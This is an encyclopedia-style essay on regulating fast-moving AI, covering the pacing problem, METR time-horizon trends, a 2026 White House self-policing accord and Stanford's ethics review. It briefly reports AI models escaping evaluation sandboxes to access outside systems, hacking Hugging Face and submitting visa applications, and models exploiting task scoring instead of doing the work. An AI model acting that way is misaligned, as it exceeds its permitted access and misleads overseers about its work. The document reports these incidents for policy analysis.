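# Regulation and oversight of AI when capabilities change faster than law

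## Why AI changes faster than the law that governs it

The regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) includes the laws, official tests, audits and company promises meant to control how developers build AI systems and how others use them. Most of these rules date from the 2020s, when general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT came into wide use. Developers now release stronger models every few months, but a legislature often takes years to pass a statute, and regulators and courts take longer still to apply it. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it.

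The complaint that law lags behind technology is older than modern AI. In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on science, warned that technology was changing faster than the laws that governed it. Specialists have since written much the same about the internet, genetic testing and nanotechnology.

### Speed and knowledge

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technologies are developing at an accelerating rate while the legal system is, if anything, slowing down. As a result, obsolete rules govern some problems, and others escape meaningful oversight.

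Law falls behind partly because legislators write it as if circumstances will not change. In 1990 the US Congress set progressively heavier duties for areas with too much ozone in the air and tied them to the ozone standard of the day, even though the law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the level and the form of the standard, the duties no longer made sense, and long litigation followed. Institutions are also slow to correct their mistakes. A 1958 law, the Delaney Clause, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals can do so at very high doses, but Congress did not change the clause until 1996.

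David Collingridge described a different difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time the bad ones appear, the technology is built into the economy. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, and once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. He went on to propose ways of keeping a technology controllable despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reread his work for what it offers current debates about responsible and accountable innovation.

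The pacing problem is about speed, while the Collingridge dilemma is about knowledge and entrenchment, though people often confuse the two. A parliament that could pass a well-drafted statute overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma because its members would not know what the technology was going to do. A parliament with perfect foresight and a three-year legislative calendar would have only the pacing problem. The distinction matters because solving one problem can make the other worse. Rules passed quickly are passed early, when lawmakers have to rely on guesses. Writers on AI policy call this the evidence dilemma.

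### Four delays

A legal response to a problem involves at least four separate delays, with different causes. Someone has to notice the problem, a public body has to decide on a rule, the rule has to take effect, and someone has to enforce it.

Outsiders are slow to notice what a new model can do because its developers see it first, and outsiders mostly test what companies choose to release. Testing is also slow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model and does not measure every one. Even after researchers publish a finding, legislators may ignore it until a scandal or disaster puts the subject on their agenda. Some of this delay is useful, since a first report can be wrong. American judges and juries had to rule on the safety of silicone breast implants before scientists had adequate data.

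Legislation is slow because legislative calendars are crowded and because legislators often agree that a statute is out of date but not on how to change it. Agencies can be slow too. US regulators must produce more and more analysis to meet statutory demands and survive court challenges, and some have nearly stopped making rules, which administrative lawyers call ossification. But the same procedures let people object to rules that will bind them, require officials to give reasons, and allow judges to strike down rules that exceed an agency's powers. A government that could skip these legislative and administrative steps could regulate AI quickly, but it could also regulate other things, such as newspapers, with just as little scrutiny.

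Companies usually get time to comply with a new rule. California adopted its zero-emission vehicle mandate in 1990 but scheduled it to begin with the 1998 model year, because manufacturers did not yet have the cars. The EU's AI Act also takes effect in stages. Some of this delay is fair, since nobody should be penalized for breaking a duty that was impossible to meet, but delaying a rule because a guidance document is unfinished is harder to defend.

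Enforcement comes last and can take longest. When a US appeals court decided the antitrust case against Microsoft in 2001, the conduct at issue was about six years old. The judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry" and that any remedy would reach a market that had already changed. Some of that delay came from the right to a defence and an appeal, which few people would want to give up. Enforcement can also be slow because there are too few investigators, or because they cannot understand the evidence, and those delays have no such justification.

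In his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, Andrew Askland gives people who value legal stability a reason to care about the delays. A predictable rule is less useful when it covers a product that no longer exists, and judges, legislators and regulators cannot apply a principle well to facts they misunderstand.

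### How fast AI improves

One of the two most common measures of AI capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one scale, so that models which took different tests can be compared. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace may have picked up since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a study in which METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

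The index ranks models well, but a ten-point gain might make a small practical difference or a very large one. A high score also doesn't show that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The second measure has a more natural unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success, p, against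 the human time, t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here a and b are the numbers that make the curve fit best, and the 50% horizon is the value of t at which a = b·log t. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The horizon has grown exponentially, and estimates of its doubling time have fallen. In METR's original data, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). METR's later estimate for models since 2023 is about 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human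 Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months and says that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single estimate in it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error. The estimates are especially weak for long tasks. In the task set it introduced in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. According to Metavert, reviewers also found that in at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, the model had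 exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and the people METR times start them without prior context, as a new contractor would. Ordinary work depends on colleagues, history and judgment, which the tasks leave out. METR's November update tried to cover some of this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from index scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its internal work and 41 times as long as those Google sees. These ratios are stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's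 measurements, but legislators are likely to encounter both.

### A 36-month law

If a rule takes L months to go from first draft to legal force, and some measure of AI doubles every D months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the rule applies. For a law that takes 36 months and a measure that doubles every seven months, the factor is 2^(36/7), or about 35. If the measure doubles every four months, the factor is 2^9, or 512.

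| Time from draft to force | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | 102 |
| 36 months | 35 | 512 | 1,024 |

If the best models could manage one-hour tasks when drafting began, then by the time a 36-month law applied they could manage 35-hour tasks on the slower trend, and 512-hour tasks, or about thirteen working weeks, on the four-month trend. Another year before the first penalty would multiply the four-month figure by eight. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. If it were 4.4 months instead of 4, a difference of 10%, the 512 hours would fall to about 290. The formula assumes that the trend continues. It supports the claim that a three-year-old picture of AI will be badly out of date, but it is too imprecise to show by how much.

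A 512-fold rise in the horizon does not mean that AI has become 512 times as dangerous. One reason is that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The size of the change also depends on the scale used. Over 36 months, at 14 points a year, the Epoch index would rise by 42 points rather than 512-fold.

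The other reason is that danger also depends on who can use the model, what it has access to, what safeguards it has, and how well prepared the potential victims are. Some dangers barely change for years, then rise suddenly when a model becomes able to carry out the last step of an attack it could previously only begin. Rapid gains in ability are therefore a reason to reassess the danger often, but they don't reliably predict what those assessments will find.

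### The law that already applies

The law seldom starts from nothing, though the arithmetic above assumes that it does. Anti-discrimination law applies to employers whether they reject applicants by software or by hand. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims about any product, and a company whose carelessness injures someone may have to pay damages. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation after the chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about fares. On this view the gap is much smaller than it looks, and a legislature that rushes to fill it may add a worse rule on top of an adequate one.

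The objection is right about a large share of everyday AI. General rules of this kind go out of date slowly because they define a wrong without specifying the technology. Of the four delays, they remove those in deciding and taking effect, but they don't shorten the delay in noticing, and they can make enforcement harder. A rejected applicant may never learn that software made the choice, and an injured person has to prove which of several companies caused the harm. Liability also works mainly after the event. That suits a wrong fare, which an airline can pay for, but is much less suitable for a large-scale cyberattack or an engineered disease, where the damage could exceed what any company owns. The pacing problem is most serious for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because existing law gives officials little insight into what these models can do before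 their developers release them.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Governments can make rules faster. US agencies sometimes use direct final rulemaking, issuing a rule without prior consultation and withdrawing it if serious objections come in. This works for uncontroversial matters, but most questions about AI are controversial. Legislatures can also make a rule easier to adjust by giving it an expiry date, scheduling reviews, or setting a broad duty in statute and leaving the detail to a body that can move faster. Adjustable rules have drawbacks too. California reviewed its zero-emission mandate every two years, which let the state correct its expectations about the technology but also led to repeated delays and gave manufacturers a reason to push for another delay.

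A third approach is to gather evidence sooner, through compulsory reports, audits and government tests, so that officials notice problems while they are small. This addresses both the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem, but only if somebody has the power to act on the evidence.

The remaining possibility is to slow the technology. Marchant thought in 2011 that history made this highly unlikely, especially for technologies with great economic or military value. Some people building AI now discuss it openly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), took up a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when they can better understand and monitor what their models do.

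## Self-policing: the White House accord of September 2026 and the argument that ethics is not enough

A government can get rules for AI fastest by letting the developers write them. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a safety pledge for frontier models. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI of every kind. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the pledge the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

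The accord is an example of soft law, meaning principles, codes and pledges that set expectations but that no court or agency can enforce directly. Soft law avoids much of the pacing problem because no legislature has to pass it, but many critics of AI ethics have argued that it cannot substitute for a statute.

### What the companies promised

The accord followed several incidents in which AI models entered computer systems without permission. Anthropic had reported four, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In each, a Claude model reached the internet from an environment where the company was evaluating it and accessed somebody else's system. By 6 August, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed at least one incident of their own. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its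 models months before those models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The text took about a week to produce. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, who began thinking about a pact at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he discussed the idea there with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and later with Jensen Huang of Nvidia. He then circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which the executives agreed to it. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped with the wording. It is unusual for a regulated industry to write the first draft of a rule, though industries often lobby over the text.

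By the count in AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the document has fewer than 400 words. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
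2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the last paragraph leaves open turning the four steps into law. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised them before.

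Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Microsoft's absence from the signatories is more striking than Amazon's because Microsoft develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

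The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", by which he meant that the companies will police each other because their own survival is at stake (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Musk said the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework". Eight days earlier, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for compulsory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, France and Russia did not join them.

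Large companies check their financial reports in much the same way, with four layers, and the accord calls for something close to the arrangement they had before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had internal controls, an outside auditor, an audit committee and a 64-page code of ethics. Its directors set part of the code aside so that the chief financial officer could run partnerships that traded with the company. Enron also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services than for the audit. Congress passed the Act the year after the collapse, keeping the layers but backing them with law. A public board now inspects the auditors, auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

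### The Super Intelligence Force and the December dates

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to deal with the companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that its heads were Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Clayton became its chair. The vice chairs are Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary.

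The force adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold (2026) explains in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. The force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", but it did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes, but they did not name a punishment.

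The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the force and the six companies agreed on one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the dates from the White House statement:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
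| Make public a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Most of these deadlines are for setting up the oversight process. A company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board committee could therefore meet before it has an audit to read. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) also notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which the controls are supposed to monitor model behavior, and that there is no date for putting the safeguards fully into practice. As reported, the schedule also lets each company choose its own auditor and write the minimum standards it will be checked against.

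The accord did well on the earlier of the four delays. The incidents were public by 6 August, and the companies signed 54 days later. The pledge applied immediately, although its first deadlines came three months later. There is no date for first enforcement because nobody is responsible for enforcing it.

### Why a promise may not be enough

The case against relying on promises of this kind runs as follows.

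1. Developing AI safely sometimes requires a company to act against its own short-term interest.
2. A code or pledge can bring this about only if the people it covers share its aims, know what it demands of them, and lose something by breaking it.
3. AI development meets these conditions poorly.
4. Competition makes matters worse, because a company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals.
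5. A promise is therefore most likely to fail when keeping it costs most, and someone outside the company must be able to make the company keep it.

Hardly anyone disputes that safety can require a company to delay a product, pay for tests that find nothing or publish an embarrassing result. People mostly disagree about whether AI developers resemble the professions in which ethical codes seem to work.

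Brent Mittelstadt took up that comparison in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, which had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt argued that these principles, which medicine has used for decades, work there because of things that AI development lacks.

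Doctors and patients share the aim of making the patient better, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI engineer works for an employer that answers to investors and customers, and the people a model harms may be neither. Over medicine's long history as a profession, doctors have also developed shared ideas of what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no equivalent tradition.

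The lack of proven methods is a more practical problem. Hospitals have ethics committees, established procedures and past cases to help them turn a principle into a decision about a patient's care. Two engineers who both believe in fairness may build systems that treat the same applicant differently, and they have no settled procedure for deciding which system follows the principle. Engineers are also harder to hold accountable. They need no licence to train a model, whereas a doctor who behaves badly enough can lose the licence to practise and face a malpractice suit.

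The comparison with medicine is only partly out of date. Developers and outside evaluators now have far better tests of what a model can do than they had in 2019, and some governments have passed laws on frontier models. But a company with a good test must still decide what result should stop a release, and AI engineering still has no equivalent of striking off a doctor. If anything, the comparison overstates what ethics can do alone, because licensing and negligence law do much to keep doctors to their code.

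Competition is a problem even for a company whose leaders are sincere. Suppose the length of the longest tasks that frontier models can do doubles every four months. If a developer spends two extra months testing a model, its rivals' newest models will be able to do tasks about 1.4 times as long by the time it is released. If all the developers tested for two more months, none would lose its place, but none can count on the others to do it. Several company leaders have called for a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that they see the difficulty. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told reporters after the accord that reducing the risks requires liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

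Some critics go further and argue that promises do harm by delaying the law that would replace them. They call this ethics washing, the use of ethical language to look responsible and keep regulation away. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 about a group of 52 experts, including himself, who had drafted ethics guidelines for the European Commission. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and said the term disappeared from the final text under pressure from members who wanted a more positive document.

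The argument combines a claim about motive with a claim about effect. Outsiders can rarely prove motive, and the accord's signatories include Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, who called it only "a start". The claim about effect can be true even if everyone is sincere. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sees it as making self-regulation Washington's official response. But Congress was deadlocked before anyone drafted the accord, so it is hard to show that the accord kept a statute from passing. Johnson even said that the principles and legislative ideas in a December 2024 House report on AI had already become obsolete.

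### When breaking a rule pays

The argument depends on what a company loses by breaking its word, and there is a simple way to put a number on that. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain against what they risk. On that view, a rule restrains a company when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that somebody detects the breach and punishes it, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the breach. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a set of safety tests and has a 20% chance of getting caught. The penalty has to be more than $50 million ÷ 0.2, or $250 million, before honesty pays.

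| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than $1 billion |
| 20% | more than $250 million |
| 50% | more than $100 million |
| 100% | more than $50 million |

A regulator can therefore make up for a low chance of detection with a large penalty, or for a modest penalty with good detection. The accord's auditors could greatly raise the chance of detection, but the accord itself imposes no penalty, so the expected penalty under it stays at zero however good the auditors are.

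The formula leaves out several things that restrain companies in practice, including reputation and pressure from staff. If exposure would cost the developer $100 million in lost customers, a legal penalty of just over $150 million is enough to deter it. Engineers who believe their employer is cutting corners may refuse the work, resign or talk to a journalist, which makes a breach more expensive and easier to detect. If resignations would cost the company $10 million whether or not the public found out, the gain falls to $40 million and the legal penalty needed falls to $100 million. A company may also keep its word because its managers think they should, without weighing the gain against the penalty.

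Ordinary legal liability, which exists independently of the accord, also gives the signatories a financial reason to take the accord seriously. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident under a California law on computer fraud, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it could face large and unpredictable legal claims.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. Penalties arrive late, and companies discount money they may have to pay years from now. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a fine imposed six years after the conduct would have to be about $443 million to deter as well as a $250 million fine imposed today. The conduct at issue in the Microsoft case was about that old when the appeals court ruled in 2001. No penalty can take more than a company owns. The person who decides to skip the test may earn a bonus this year and have left by the time the company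 pays. The public learned of many of the 2026 incidents from the companies themselves, and punishing them heavily for what they admit could lead them to admit less.

The formula also assumes that managers know p, F and G, which they don't. It is more useful for showing what a rule lacks than for setting the size of a fine.

### What codes and pledges have changed

The most direct test of a code of ethics for programmers found that telling participants to consider the code made no observable difference to their ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 11 short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, and compared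 their answers with those of a control group.

This is good evidence that showing people a code does little on its own. It is weaker evidence about a code that an organisation teaches, discusses and enforces for years, and people may not act at work as they say they would in invented scenarios. With 168 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

Research on students offers some evidence that codes can work in the right setting. McCabe and Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges for *Academic Dishonesty* (1993) and found less reported cheating at those with honour codes. Cheating was also less common where students thought that others would report them and that the penalties were severe, as Becker's condition predicts. It was most closely tied to how much students believed their classmates cheated, a factor the condition leaves out. The survey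 cannot establish cause, because honest students may prefer colleges with honour codes.

Inside technology companies, responsible-AI staff often have too little power to change a product. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed people in these jobs, who described struggling to get attention in organisations built around product launches, where managers reward what they can measure and frequent reorganisations break up working relationships. Those who raised concerns did so at some personal risk. Sociologists call the result decoupling, meaning that the company has a policy but its daily practice changes little. A related term, symbolic compliance, means adopting the visible signs of following a rule without changing what the organisation does. The December schedule would be easy to satisfy in this way, because a team, a contract and a committee meeting are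 all visible signs.

The closest precedent for the accord is a set of eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. All of the accord's six signatories except xAI were among these sixteen. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored each company's public record against a detailed rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

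Those scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, and a company with poor security could score well. The company with the highest score in 2025 was the one whose models hacked Hugging Face in 2026, reportedly after its executives had ignored warnings from staff. The study therefore can't establish how many promises the companies broke, but it shows that two years later outsiders often had no way to find out.

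An older industry provides a better test of conduct. American chemical manufacturers launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. Members did not improve faster, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join to benefit from the programme's reputation. The trade association later made outside certification a condition of membership.

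### What soft law can do

Defenders of soft law can accept most of this evidence and still want more soft law. Marchant, whose account of the pacing problem appears in the previous section, has argued for years that it is often the only kind of law that can keep up with a new technology. Companies and governments can adopt it in weeks and revise it when it proves wrong, and it can apply across borders without a treaty. A bad pledge is also much easier to abandon than a bad statute, which is an advantage under the evidence dilemma. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a step towards a self-regulatory standard but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

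Marchant acknowledges that soft law does not enforce itself. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019, and only about three in ten mentioned any means of enforcement. He proposes attaching soft law to institutions that already have power. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that ignores a standard. A government department or a bank can write the standard into a purchasing contract and sue for breach of contract if the supplier ignores it. If the six companies' customers began to require a clean audit report, the accord could gain force without any action by Congress.

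A public promise can also become enforceable through consumer law. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, including a company's false claims about its own conduct. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so Facebook at first accepted only an order, which became final in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

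This route could in principle apply to the accord, and the FTC's chairman is a vice chair of the force that oversees it. But Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC. The accord's wording is another obstacle. A company makes a false statement if it says it has hired an auditor when it has not, but saying it "will aim" to hold a meeting promises very little.

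Soft law sometimes becomes statute, as the accord's last paragraph allows. Legislators get a draft that companies have already tried, and companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors bound too. The Biden commitments got as far as an executive order, issued three months after the first companies signed, that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

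Self-policing has worked in at least one dangerous industry, in roughly the way Trump described. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and grade one another's plants. Joseph Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the utilities took the institute seriously because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may be in a similar position. But the nuclear utilities also had a regulator that could close a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board for changes. Its criticism carried more weight because the plant was already closed, and the company's top managers left.

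The other reply defends ethics itself. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti argued that critics of corporate ethics had begun to dismiss moral reasoning altogether, as if it were only a public relations tool. Deciding which harms a law should prevent and whose interests count requires ethical judgment, as does calling a company's ethics programme a sham.

Law also depends on the people who carry it out. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, showed how American employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating equal-opportunity offices and written procedures, which displayed compliance whether or not they changed who got hired and promoted. An AI company with a hostile culture could respond to a compulsory audit in the same way, showing the auditor the right documents and running the risky experiment somewhere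 else. An employee who cares about safety may notice this long before an inspector does. The French lawyer Eric Barbry made a related point about the accord, telling AFP that companies cannot simply ignore such voluntary codes, even though nobody can punish companies for breaking them.

### What has to come from outside

Ethics does make some difference. Companies kept a fair number of their 2023 promises, as far as outsiders could tell, and OpenAI's own staff reportedly saw the danger before any official did. Statutes are also not the only remedy, since a contract, an insurer or a consumer protection order can make a promise costly to break.

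The argument that ethics is not enough holds in a narrower form. Ethics cannot replace external governance where a company gains a lot from breaking a rule, controls the evidence of the breach, and leaves other people to bear the harm. Frontier development often meets all three conditions. In those cases, someone the company does not control needs a way to find out what happened and the power to act on it. A pledge may therefore be adequate for, say, sharing research on safety methods, where a company has little to gain by cheating, but inadequate for deciding whether a dangerous model is ready for release.

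The accord could meet part of the first requirement, provided the auditors get real access and can report to someone other than the client who pays them. It does not meet any of the second. If one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January 2027, the Super Intelligence Force and the other five companies can object, but the accord gives none of them the power to impose a penalty.

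## Review before research begins: Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A funder can withhold money from researchers, a power nobody has over the companies that signed the accord. Since 2020, Stanford University has used that power to make AI researchers consider, before they start, how their work could harm society. Its Ethics and Society Review needed no statute, and a faculty panel usually handles a proposal in one to two weeks.

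### What review boards leave out

American universities already review research on people through committees called institutional review boards. A board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and researchers may not collect data from participants until it approves. In 1972, the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Two years later, Congress made review boards compulsory for much federally funded research. A board checks that participants give informed consent and that the risks to them are reasonable given the expected benefits.

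Most AI research falls outside this system because it has no human subjects. A human subject is a living person from whom a researcher obtains data by intervention or interaction, or about whom the researcher obtains identifiable private information. The National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* dates this wording to 1981. A team that trains a model on public text usually has no human subjects under this definition. *AgentForesight* (2026), a paper on predicting when groups of AI agents will fail, answers "not applicable" to a conference form's question about board approval.

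Even when a board reviews an AI project, it has to ignore most of the harm the project could do to society. Under the Common Rule, the regulation that governs these boards, they are not supposed to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board can ask whether volunteers in a face recognition study agreed to have their pictures taken, but not what a police force might do with the finished system. The restriction has a sensible purpose, since almost any research could eventually hurt somebody, and a committee that could veto a study for its political consequences could also suppress unwelcome findings.

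Many other countries consider long-term implications for society in research ethics review, according to *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024). In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, SACHRP, a US federal advisory committee, urged boards to reduce the risks that studies create for people who are not subjects, but this would still leave out many later uses of the results.

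### How the Stanford review works

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR* how they designed the process around a grant programme, because many AI researchers never need a review board's approval but most need funding. They partnered with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds research across the university.

Applicants attach a statement of about one page to their grant proposal. Under the instructions in Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, they should describe each risk, give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit to a specific step in their own research design. They should cover only risks that arise once the research leaves the lab, because the institutional review board handles the others. Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it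 was unlikely, so the organisers began asking for a response to each risk.

HAI judges scientific merit first and sends the review panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a field close to the project and one from a different discipline. The first panels included anthropologists, computer scientists, historians, philosophers and medical researchers. Each reader writes comments for the applicants and privately rates their concern about the proposal from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, then either clears a proposal or asks the applicants to reply. The exchange continues by email or in meetings until the panel recommends funding or, as a last resort, recommends against it. HAI makes the final decision and releases the money only when the review is complete.

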